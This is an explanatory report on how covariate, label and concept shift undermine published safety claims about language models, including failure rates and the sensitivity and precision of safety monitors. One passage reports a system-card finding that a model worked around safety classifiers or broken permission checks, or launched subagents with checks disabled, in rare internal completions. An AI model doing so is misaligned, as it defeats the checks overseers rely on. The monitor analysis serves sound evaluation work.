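# Covariate, label and concept shift in safety claims about language models

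## What a safety claim assumes about traffic, and the three ways traffic can change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a statistical model and the data the model receives in use. Researchers have studied it for more than two decades, mostly in classifiers such as spam filters and diagnostic tests, but it also affects large language models. Developers test these models before release and publish safety claims based on the results. The tests use a particular set of requests, and graders judge the answers by a particular set of rules. After release, people send other requests, and the developer sometimes rewrites the rules. A claim that was true of the tests may then be false of the deployed model, even though the model itself has not changed.

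A request is everything the model receives before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions and the earlier turns of a conversation. Traffic is the stream of requests a deployed model receives. A safety claim rests on an assessment, which is a set of labelled tests done at a known time on known requests.

### The population and the standard behind a claim

A developer might claim that its model gives an unsafe response to 2% of harmful requests. This figure is realistic. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model), reports that Anthropic, Claude's developer, measured a harmless response rate of 97.84% on single requests that broke its rules, which leaves a failure rate of about 2%.

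A claim that a model fails on 2% of harmful requests has no meaning without the population of requests and the standard used to judge them. The population could be blunt one-line demands for bomb recipes or long conversations that approach the same subject gradually, and we shouldn't expect one model to fail equally often on both. The standard is the rule that decides which requests are harmful and which responses are unsafe. For example, a general account of how a poison works is unsafe under some standards, while under others only doses and methods are.

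Developers usually supply some of this in the surrounding text. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from production traffic and from human red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. This identifies the population, but the requests were chosen for difficulty, so the failure rate on them may differ from the rate in ordinary traffic. The standard is OpenAI's own policy and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and an automated grader scores outputs against them. Anthropic bases much of its testing on its Usage Policy. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on claude.ai, its chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The system prompt is part of the request, so tests with and without it sample different populations.

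The tested population changes too. Anthropic updated its tests of long conversations for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep pace with new adversarial behaviour. This is sensible, but it means that this year's percentage and last year's may measure different things.

Engineers of vehicles and robots have a more settled way of handling the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) treat every safety claim as conditional on an "operational design domain", a description of the system and the conditions in which it will work. Once the system leaves that domain, the guarantees no longer hold. A chatbot with an open text box has no comparable domain. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit of its alignment tests when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, 2026, to add that an absence of observed failures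 does not establish reliability across settings.

### Two labels where the classical theory has one

Each request x has a label y, harmful or harmless. The model answers x with a response r. The verdict v is the correct judgement of whether r is unsafe under the standard in force.

The classical theory has only the label y. A spam filter reads an email x and guesses y, and it is wrong when the guess differs from the label, so finding errors is mechanical once someone has labelled the email. A language model writes a text instead of guessing y, and somebody then has to judge whether that text is safe. This judgment, v, cannot be worked out from y alone. If a user asks for working malware and the model declines, the request is harmful but the response is safe. If a parent asks about a child's medicine and the model gives a dangerous dose, the request is harmless but the response is unsafe.

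For a request drawn at random from the traffic, the four quantities fit together like this:

p(x, y, r, v) = p(x) · p(y|x) · p(r|x) · p(v|x, r)

Here p(x) is the mix of requests, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given request counts as harmful. The factor p(r|x) is the model, whose response depends only on the request and some randomness. It stays fixed throughout. Finally, p(v|x, r) is the probability that a given response to a given request counts as unsafe. The standard affects both p(y|x) and p(v|x, r), and a developer can change its rule for requests without changing its rule for responses, or the reverse.

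Safety claims often conflate three quantities. The base rate is the share of requests in the traffic that are harmful, p(y = harmful). The failure rate per harmful request is p(v = unsafe | y = harmful), and estimating it requires request labels to count the harmful requests and verdicts to count the unsafe responses among them. The rate of unsafe responses per million requests is a million times p(v = unsafe), which covers both harmful and harmless requests. Developers also measure excessive caution. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests separately from the rate of needless refusals of benign ones.

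### Two factorisations, three shifts

The classical definitions use only the joint distribution of x and y. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it, and both are always correct:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In an invented sample of 10,000 requests, 2,000 concern computer security, and 80 of those are harmful. Of the other 8,000, 20 are harmful. There are two ways to calculate the share of requests that are both harmful and about security, and both give 0.8%. One can multiply the share of requests about security (20%) by the share of those that are harmful (4%), or multiply the share of requests that are harmful (1%) by the share of those that are about security (80%). The first method, which splits requests by topic, suits a change in what people ask about, while the second, which splits them by label, suits a change in how many people mean harm.

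**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) but not in p(y|x). The mix of requests changes, but the correct label for any request or response stays the same. Suppose a service opens in Indonesia and a fifth of its traffic is soon in Indonesian. An Indonesian request for malware is harmful today and would have been harmful last year. The base rate may well change as a result of the new mix. In the invented traffic, if security requests doubled to 4,000 in 10,000 and 4% of them were still harmful, the number of harmful requests would rise from 100 to 175.

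**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. The base rate of harmful requests changes, but the mix of requests within the harmful and harmless groups does not. A typical example is a wave of malicious users who ask for the same things, in the same words and proportions, as the malicious users already there. In the invented traffic, harmful requests might triple to 300, with 80% of them still about security. A higher base rate alone does not make a label shift. In the covariate example above, security rose from 80% to 91% of harmful requests, so p(x|y) changed. It would also change if a wave of attackers used a new trick.

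**Concept shift** is a change in the labelling standard that gives the same request or response a different correct label. The obvious cause is a revised content policy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it kept the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, except that it permitted the search for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels while still blocking it in compiled binaries. A set of test requests labelled under the earlier rule would now contain some wrong labels, even though the requests have not changed. Similarly, if a developer decides that a general account of a poison is no longer acceptable, the request keeps its label, but an old response that gave such an account is now labelled unacceptable.

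After the label shift in the invented traffic, about 11% of security requests would be harmful, up from 4%. If x records only the topic, p(y|x) has changed even though the standard for what counts as harmful has not. This happens because "security" is a coarse description, and the mix of requests it covers has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) makes the general observation that a change in the class shares alters p(y|x) even when the classes keep the same meaning. The definition of concept shift therefore refers to the standard and the full request, not to the rate of harm within a topic. Even under this definition, the kinds of shift can occur together or be mistaken for one another.

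All three definitions also apply to responses, with the request and response together as the input and the verdict as the label. Because the model is fixed, the mix of these pairs can change only if the mix of requests changes.

### Where the terms come from

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 for the case where the inputs at evaluation follow a different distribution from the inputs in the observed data.

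Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker illustrate label shift with a medical example in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). A classifier is trained on a study that recruited equal numbers of people with and without a disease, then applied to the general population, where the share of sick people is different and unknown. They assume that sick people in the study resemble sick people in the population, and that the same holds for healthy people, which is reasonable if the study chose its subjects by diagnosis alone. They wrote of new "a priori probabilities"; the same change was later called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "label shift", and González and colleagues list several more names.

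The umbrella term "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a public smoking ban. The ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given smoking habits.

By 2012, researchers were defining these terms inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected rival definitions, including one of "covariate shift" under which p(y|x) changes, though most definitions hold it constant. The paper proposed the definitions of covariate and label shift that are now common, but it restricted covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent. It restricted label shift to problems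 where the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. Requests to a language model fit both descriptions, because the label comes from applying the standard to the request, but a user's bad intentions also shape what the user writes. This report therefore drops the restriction and defines each shift only by what changes and what stays the same.

Usage still varies for the term "concept shift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues require p(x) to stay fixed where the input causes the label, and Hodge and colleagues require it in all cases. Some earlier definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote require only that the definitions of the classes change. González and colleagues keep p(x) fixed in their experiments but mention an epidemic in which a mutation gives the disease new symptoms, so that the inputs change as well. The narrow definition allows cleaner experiments but suits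 deployed models badly. Traffic keeps changing while a developer revises its policy, so a policy change would usually have no name under that definition. From here on, concept shift means a change in the correct label of the same request or response, whether or not the mix of requests changes too.

### Scarce labels, and the tools that work without them

If every request and response in deployment came with its correct label, shift would be a small problem, because the developer could count the failures again. Labels are scarce because someone has to judge each item under the standard, and most items are harmless. A reviewer who read 5,000 random requests from the invented traffic would expect to find about 50 harmful ones and, at a failure rate of 2%, one unsafe response among the answers to them. If the base rate were one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to read about 500,000 requests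 to find 50 harmful ones. Users' conversations are also private, which limits who may read them. Finally, developers rarely learn what someone did with an answer, while a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted.

The labels a developer does get can come from a skewed sample of conversations. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe lenders who see defaults only among the applicants they approved. Similarly, a developer whose reviewers see only suspicious conversations has no labels for the ones that looked innocent. Automated graders can label every conversation, but their labels are estimates that someone has to check against human judgement.

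This explains the interest in label-free estimators. Such an estimator takes old labelled data, usually from the assessment, and new unlabelled traffic. It also needs an assumption about what has stayed the same, because otherwise nothing would connect the old labels to the new requests. It produces one number for the new traffic, either a failure rate or a base rate, and need not identify which requests are harmful. González and colleagues define a quantifier, their term for a tool that estimates the base rate, as a function that takes a whole sample and returns a share between 0 and 1.

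Many of these methods lean on a monitor, a classifier or model that flags requests or responses as harmful in deployment. A monitor for requests does guess y, so the classical theory applies to it directly. Three rates describe it. **Sensitivity**, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that it flags. **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

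precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests in the invented traffic and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Only 90 of its 288 flags are correct, so its precision is about 31%. Precision is this low because harmless requests are so much more common that even 2% of them outnumber the harmful ones. A developer can usually raise sensitivity by letting the monitor flag on weaker evidence, but this also increases false positives. Anthropic openly made this trade-off with Claude Fable 5, tuning its classifiers to be cautious and accepting some flags on benign requests. For a monitor that reads responses, the same three definitions apply, with unsafe responses in place of harmful requests.

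## What each kind of shift does to a stated failure rate

Take an invented service that receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its base rate is 0.1%. The model gives an unsafe response to 2% of the harmful requests and to 0.001% of the harmless ones. That makes 20 unsafe responses to harmful requests and about 10 to harmless ones, or about 30 per million requests. If b is the base rate, h the failure rate per harmful request and g the failure rate per harmless request, then

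unsafe responses per million = 1,000,000 · (b·h + (1 − b)·g)

The developer's figure for h comes from an assessment of 1,000 harmful requests. Of these, 900 were in English, and the model failed on 9 (1%). The other 100 were in a second language, and the model failed on 11 (11%). The overall failure rate was 20 in 1,000, or 2%. On release day the traffic has the same nine-to-one language split, so the claim is true when the developer publishes it.

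The rate g is harder to obtain. At a rate of 0.001%, a developer would expect one failure in 100,000 harmless tests. If the true rate were 0.002%, the total would be 40 unsafe responses per million instead of 30. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a similar difficulty with conversations that involve psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. These conversations are so rare that small differences in how OpenAI measures them can change the reported numbers considerably.

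Each shift below starts from this service. All figures except the failure rate are per million requests.

| | Harmful requests | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Failure rate per harmful request | Unsafe responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | about 30 |
| Label shift | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | about 210 |
| Covariate shift | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | about 70 |
| Concept shift | 3,000 | 1,920 | 64% | about 1,930 |

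### Label shift: ten times as many harmful requests

Suppose the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and nine in ten harmful requests are still in English. The model now receives 10,000 harmful requests per million and fails on 200 of them. Harmless requests still add about 10 unsafe responses, so the total is about 210, seven times what it was. The failure rate per harmful request is still 2%, because only b has changed in the formula.

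A published rate of "2% of harmful requests" would still be right, but one of "30 per million" would be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains both kinds of claim. It gives the share of harmful test requests that received a harmless response. It also reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The second rate depends on how often staff give the model tasks where a check blocks it, so it could rise without any change in the model.

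The 2% figure still holds only if the new harmful requests resemble the old ones. Machine learning researchers argued over this assumption in 2005. They often judged classifiers by the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, partly because the curve was supposed to stay the same when the base rate changed. Webb and Ting objected that the base rate seldom changes by itself. In their example, someone plays golf only when free and when conditions are pleasant. If this person starts to play more often, the weather or the person's schedule has changed, and a classifier's error rates will probably change too.

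Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted the objection for cases like golf, where the inputs determine the class. They did not accept it for cases like an infection, where the class produces the inputs and the number of patients can rise while the symptoms stay the same. They also described a harder case, fraud on mobile-phone accounts. Fraudsters fall into groups with different habits, and if one group grows faster than the rest, the classifier's error rates may change even though the class still produces the inputs.

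Malicious users of a language model probably resemble the fraudsters more than the patients. A trick for getting past the model's refusals can spread through one forum or one language while other misuse stays level. If all 9,000 extra harmful requests in the example were in the second language, the model would fail on 11% of them, adding 990 failures to the original 20. The failure rate per harmful request would be 10.1%, and the total would be about 1,020 per million, nearly five times the total under a pure label shift with the same rise in the base rate. A developer who knows only that the base rate has risen tenfold can't tell which total applies.

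### Covariate shift: the same base rate in a new mix of languages

Now return to the release-day traffic and let the service grow abroad until half its requests are in each language. One request in 1,000 is still harmful in either language, so the base rate stays at 0.1%. The model still fails on 1% of harmful requests in English and 11% in the second language. If w is the share of harmful requests in the second language,

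h = (1 − w) · 1% + w · 11%

On release day, w was 10%, so the model failed on 2% of harmful requests. Now w is 50%, and the model fails on 6%. Failures on harmful requests therefore rise from 20 to 60 per million requests. Total failures rise to about 70 per million, provided that the model fails on harmless requests equally often in both languages.

The 2% was a correctly measured average over the old mix. The developer can recover the 6% by reweighting the old labels, a method described later, because the assessment recorded the language of each request. A single pooled figure would not have been enough. By the formula, no mix of these two languages can raise h above 11%, but a third language, absent from the tests, could have any failure rate.

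Groups of real requests can differ this much. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt, so the failure rates were 5.33% and 0.47%. The ratio is about eleven to one, the same as for the invented languages. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds in production, so neither figure is the failure rate of the whole deployed system. But a change in the share of traffic that carries the system prompt is a change of mix. If harmful requests were evenly split between the two settings, the model would fail on 2.9% of them.

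If the standard gives every full request a definite label, the label shift in the previous example also meets the definition of a covariate shift, because even a tenfold rise in harmful requests leaves p(y|x) unchanged. González and colleagues point out that the two notions can overlap, and they remove the ambiguity by requiring p(x|y) to change in a covariate shift. Under that convention, which this report also uses, only the present example is a covariate shift. The share of harmful requests written in English fell from nine in ten to half, whereas it did not change in the label shift.

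### Concept shift: a new rule for the same requests

On release day, 2,000 of every million requests ask for a general explanation of how some poison works. These requests count as harmless under the standard, and the model answers 95% of them. The developer then prohibits such explanations. Nothing else changes, including the requests users send and the responses they get.

The 2,000 requests about poisons now count as harmful, which raises the number of harmful requests from 1,000 to 3,000 per million. The model's 1,900 answers about poisons now count as unsafe. With the 20 earlier failures, that makes 1,920 failures on 3,000 harmful requests, or 64%. Adding about 10 unsafe responses to harmless requests brings the total to about 1,930 unsafe responses per million requests. This is by far the largest increase of the three, but comparing the traffic before and after the change would show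 no difference. The model still fails on 2% of the original 1,000 requests, so the old claim remains true if the developer states the old rule alongside it.

How much the failure rate jumps depends on how readily the model answered the newly prohibited requests, and a well-tuned model answers harmless requests readily. In Anthropic's tests of benign requests on sensitive subjects, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai. Those rates are good under the present policy, but if Anthropic banned one of those subjects without changing the model or its prompts, nearly every response on the subject could count as a failure.

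A developer can also change only the rule for grading responses. Anthropic grades its single-turn harmful tests conservatively. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use. A developer who considered this advice safe would compute a lower failure rate from the same transcripts.

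*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers after dataset shift, describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between input and label has changed in an unknown way. A content policy is a partial exception because the developer wrote the new rule. The developer still doesn't know how much of the traffic the rule covers or how the model responds to that traffic. The example gives both numbers (2,000 requests and 95%), but a real developer would have to measure them.

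### A monitor under the same three shifts

The service also has a monitor that flags harmful requests, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under label shift both rates stay the same, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, changes a lot. The counts are per million requests.

| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | Harmful requests missed |
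|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 100 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | 1,000 |

Nearly all traffic is harmless in every row, so the number of false flags hardly changes, while the number of correct flags grows with the number of harmful requests. People tend to overlook this effect when they judge a test by its accuracy alone. Psychologists call this error the base-rate fallacy.

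*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out the consequences for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Sensitivity matters much less. At the 0.001% rate, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 70% would reduce precision only from 66% to 58%.

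The invented monitor behaves the same way. At a base rate of 0.1%, perfect sensitivity would raise its precision from 47% to just 50%, while a false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise it to 90%. Precision matters because people have to act on the flags. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

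A precision figure should therefore be reported with its base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's unethical behaviour, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. This is based on the rate of malicious user queries, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Its lenient standard for a useful monitor is that it misses no more than 25% of cases and that at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the models tested met both conditions. A monitor that just met both would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%, and at a base rate of 0.1% its precision would be under 3%.

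Covariate shift can change the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% in English and 45% in the second language, and its false-positive rates are 0.08% and 0.28%. In the release-day mix, these average to the stated 90% and 0.1%. Once each language makes up half the traffic, sensitivity falls to 70% and the false-positive rate rises to 0.18%. Precision drops from 47% to 28% even though the base rate has not changed.

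*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured this effect on real requests. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign messages from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, filtered in the same way. The pools differed in language, among other things. English made up 46% of the WildChat messages and 79% of the LMSYS ones. If the invented monitor's false-positive rate rose by the same factors, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would fall from 47% to between 20% and 31%.

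Webb and Ting's disagreement with their critics has a parallel in medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) as stable for practical purposes, though it allows that features of the population can make them vary with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* presents a model in which they vary a lot. In the model, a person has the disease when an underlying quantity passes a fixed threshold, so the disease becomes rarer as the population's average falls. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises, with a variation of 30% across the range considered. One would expect this if the remaining patients are mostly mild cases, which a test misses more easily.

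Requests also vary in how harmful they are. A service that opens to a wider public may get fewer blatant requests and proportionally more borderline ones, and its monitor would then miss a larger share of the harmful requests. The textbook advice is a reasonable first approximation when only the number of cases changes, but for a monitor on open-ended traffic it is an assumption that someone should test.

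Concept shift changes which flags are correct without changing which requests the monitor flags. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) identifies two ways a deployed safety classifier can fail. Either the traffic shifts, or the policy the classifier learned in training differs from the deployer's. The invented monitor has the second problem after the ban on accounts of poisons. If it flags the 2,000 newly banned requests at its usual rate for harmless ones, it catches 2 of them. It then flags 902 of 3,000 harmful requests, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%. Its precision is still about 47%, so a reviewer who checked only the flagged requests would miss the drop in sensitivity.

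The result would be different if 900 of the monitor's 999 false flags had been on these requests about poisons. The ban would make those flags correct, so precision would rise to 95%, and sensitivity would fall only to 60%.

### Which claims keep their numbers

The table applies to claims that state a number for current traffic under the current standard. The figures come from the invented service.

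| Claim | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per harmful request | Stays valid, because the mix of harmful requests is the same (2%) | Changes if the mix moves towards harmful requests on which the model fails more or less often (2% to 6%) | Changes if the new rule alters which requests are harmful or which responses to them are unsafe (2% to 64%) |
| Unsafe responses per million requests | Changes with the base rate (30 to 210) | Changes if the new mix has a different average failure rate (30 to 70) | Changes if the new rule alters the verdict on responses the model gives (30 to 1,930) |
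| Monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate | Both stay valid, because harmful and harmless requests each look as they did (90% and 0.1%) | Either may change, because the monitor is better at some requests than others (90% to 70%; 0.1% to 0.18%) | Either may change, because the same flags now meet different labels (sensitivity 90% to 30%) |
| Monitor's precision | Changes with the base rate (47% to 90%) | May change through either of the monitor's rates or the base rate (47% to 28%) | May rise, fall or stay put, depending on which requests the monitor already flagged (47%, or 95% if it already flagged many of the banned requests) |

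A shift can change the failure rate without making the claim false. If the developer had claimed a failure rate of "at most 3%", the claim would have stayed true until the second language made up more than a fifth of harmful requests. A shift towards English would have lowered the rate, to 1% if the second language disappeared. Tests on deliberately hard requests, such as those OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, probably leave a similar margin between the stated rate and the rate in ordinary use, because the model should fail less often on ordinary requests.

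Some shifts make a system look safer without making it safer. When the base rate in the example rises to 1%, the monitor's precision climbs to 90%, but it misses ten times as many harmful requests. A looser standard can also lower the failure rate without any change in the responses. If 400 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 15 of the 20 failures fell in a category that the developer decided to permit, the rate would drop from 2% to 0.8%. Two shifts can also cancel out in the overall rate of unsafe responses. If the harmful requests became half English and half in the second language while the base rate fell to a third of its old value, the service would still produce about 30 unsafe responses per million, but each harmful request would be three times as likely to get one.

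## Why unlabelled traffic cannot by itself show that a claim still holds

A developer who wants to know whether an old failure rate still holds usually has only the labelled assessment and new, unlabelled traffic. Collecting more traffic doesn't help, because the same change in traffic can be consistent with several failure rates. To choose between them, the developer needs either an assumption or some new labels.

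### One change in the traffic, several base rates

In another invented service, 100 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a base rate chosen to keep the numbers simple. One ambiguous wording, a question about getting into a locked phone, appears in 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The wording therefore appears in 80 harmful and 90 harmless requests, or 17% of the traffic. A few months later it appears in 24% of the traffic, and the developer has no new labels.

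If the developer assumes a covariate shift, a request with the wording is as likely to be harmful as before. That was true of 80 in 170 requests with the wording (47%) and 20 in 830 of the rest (2.4%). Applied to the new traffic, these shares give

240 · 80/170 + 760 · 20/830 ≈ 113 + 18 = 131 harmful requests per 1,000

so the base rate has risen from 10% to 13.1%.

If the developer assumes a label shift, harmful and harmless requests each look as they did before. The wording still appears in 80% of one group and 10% of the other, and the base rate b has to satisfy

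0.8 · b + 0.1 · (1 − b) = 0.24

which gives b = 20%. If the developer allows for a concept shift as well, the old labels no longer constrain the new ones, and the traffic is compatible with any base rate at all.

Suppose the model answers every request that uses a particular wording and declines all others, and that an answer is unsafe exactly when the request is harmful.

| Assumption | Base rate | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 | Failure rate per harmful request |
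|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (old traffic, labelled) | 10% | 80 | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 13.1% | 113 | 86% |
| Label shift | 20% | 160 | 80% |
| Concepts may change | anything | 0 to 240 | anything |

Under covariate shift, a claim of "at most 120 unsafe responses per 1,000 requests" would be true, and a claim that the model fails on 80% of harmful requests would be false. Under label shift, the reverse would hold.

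The upper limit of 240 holds under any shift, as long as refusals never count as unsafe, because the number of unsafe answers can't exceed the total number of answers. Counting answers gives such a limit for any model, but for a chatbot that answers nearly every prompt, the limit is close to 100% of prompts and supports no useful claim.

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes rule out a label shift. Any mix of the old harmful and harmless requests would contain the wording in 10% to 80% of traffic, so a share of 85% would show that something else had happened. A covariate shift is harder to rule out, because it allows any new mix of the requests already seen. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish the two kinds of shift from the data alone.

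### The identifiability result

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) worked out when a classifier's accuracy on new data is identifiable. They supposed that the developer knows the old joint distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution p(x) without sampling error. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data is then identifiable if and only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow exactly one p(y|x) for the new data.

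One half of the proof covers the case where only one p(y|x) is possible. The developer can then compute the classifier's chance of error on each input and average it over the new traffic.

For the other half, suppose two versions of p(y|x), A and B, remain possible and differ on some inputs that occur in the new traffic. Suppose also that a classifier predicts "harmless" wherever harm is more likely under A than under B, and "harmful" wherever it is less likely. On every input where the versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under A than under B. Its overall error therefore depends on which version is true, and we can't tell from the data which one that is.

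In the example, let A be the label-shift version and B the covariate-shift version. Among requests with the wording, 67% are harmful under A and 47% under B. Among those without it, 5.3% are harmful under A and 2.4% under B. Harm is more likely under A in both groups, so the monitor constructed in the proof never flags anything. Its error rate is therefore the base rate of harm, which is 20% under A and 13.1% under B.

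The theorem covers all classifiers, while a developer has one system, which may be an exception. For example, a model that declined every request would have no unsafe responses under any labelling. For a model that gives answers, the rate of unsafe responses is the average of p(v = unsafe | x, r) over the new requests and responses. Unlabelled traffic contains the requests and responses but not the verdicts, so it cannot by itself determine this rate.

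Garg and colleagues therefore conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method calculates its estimate from the old labelled data and the new inputs. The same data always give the same estimate, which can't be right both when the base rate is 13.1% and when it is 20%. Methods that reweight old results or solve for the new base rate work if the user assumes the right kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of performance estimation commonly assume that p(y|x) is unchanged. A developer who assumed this here when the shift was in fact a label shift would overlook 69 of the 200 harmful requests in every 1,000.

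Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two classes whose inputs follow two bell curves, φ₀ and φ₁. The share of class 0 changes from α to β. They state that the covariate and label assumptions then give different error rates for every classifier. This is too strong, and it comes from a wrong sign in the last line of their derivation. With the sign corrected,

error under covariate shift − error under label shift = (α − β) · (K₁ − K₀)

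Here p(x) is the old input distribution, K₁ is the total of the weight φ₀(x)·φ₁(x)/p(x) over all inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1, and K₀ is the same total for class 0. The two errors are equal whenever K₁ = K₀. If the classes were equally common in the old data, a threshold halfway between the curves makes K₁ and K₀ equal.

The same thing can happen with requests. Suppose half of the old requests are harmful, and the wording appears in 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. A monitor flags every request with the wording, and the share of such requests rises from 50% to 62%. The base rate of harmful requests is now 57.2% under covariate shift and 70% under label shift, yet the monitor makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 requests in both cases. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two answers differ, such as a monitor that never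 flags anything. The equal totals would not reassure the developer much anyway, because the monitor misses 76 harmful requests per 1,000 under covariate shift and 140 under label shift.

### When the text settles the label

The two assumptions disagree in these examples because the wording does not determine whether a request is harmful. Suppose instead that the wording appeared in every harmful request and in no harmless one, and that its share of traffic rose from 10% to 24%. Both assumptions would then give a base rate of harmful requests of 24%.

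González and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a classifier is trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then used only on 0s and 1s. The proportions of the digits have changed, but people still write a 1 the same way, and a shape that was a 1 before is still a 1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says that methods based on label shift are often the better choice in such cases because labels are simpler to work with than high-dimensional inputs.

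Some labelling standards judge only the text of a request, so a request for working malware is harmful whoever sends it. Others also consider what the sender intends to do. The owner of a locked phone and a thief may type the same question, but under such a standard only the thief's request is harmful. If more thieves send requests, and they write as the earlier thieves did, a larger share of requests with the same text will be harmful. In the main example, the share of harmful requests among those with the wording rises from 47% to 67%. As with the earlier security requests, p(y|x) has changed although the labelling rule has not, so a method that assumes covariate shift gives the wrong answer.

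A developer could avoid the ambiguity by adopting a standard based only on the text. The label would then be definite, and a claim stated under that standard could stay true even though more of the answers would go to thieves.

Hidden intent is an extreme case of a general problem that Tasche (2022) analysed in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift can hold for the full input but fail for a summary of it. Tasche proved that, as long as the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones, a summary is sure to preserve covariate shift only if it keeps everything in the full input that bears on the label. In one example with two bell curves, Tasche replaced the input with a yes-or-no flag for values above a threshold, and the usual calculation then gave the wrong base rate.

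In the locked-phone traffic, suppose that 100 of the 170 requests with the wording also mention a repair shop, and that 10 of these are harmful, while the other 70 requests are all harmful. The wording now appears in 240 requests. If all the extra requests mention a repair shop, 87 of the 240 are harmful. If none of them do, 150 are harmful. In both cases the full text has undergone a covariate shift. A developer who recorded which requests mention a repair shop could calculate the right number, but one who recorded only the wording would calculate 113 in both cases.

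Label shift doesn't have this weakness. If harmful requests as a group look the same as before, they also look the same in any summary, and so do harmless ones. A developer can therefore reduce each request to a monitor's flag and still estimate the base rate, whereas under covariate shift the flag usually discards too much. When the missing detail is the user's hidden intent, nobody can record it, so label shift is often the more plausible assumption. It still requires new malicious users to write like the old ones, and the earlier example of phone fraud gives a reason to doubt that.

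### A new standard leaves no trace in the traffic

A detector of distribution shift compares new inputs with old ones and raises an alarm when they differ. If only the standard changes, as in the earlier ban on accounts of poisons, any statistic computed from the requests has the same distribution before and after the change. Including the responses doesn't help, because the model is fixed. Complaints from users might help, but a complaint carries some information about the verdict, so the data are no longer unlabelled.

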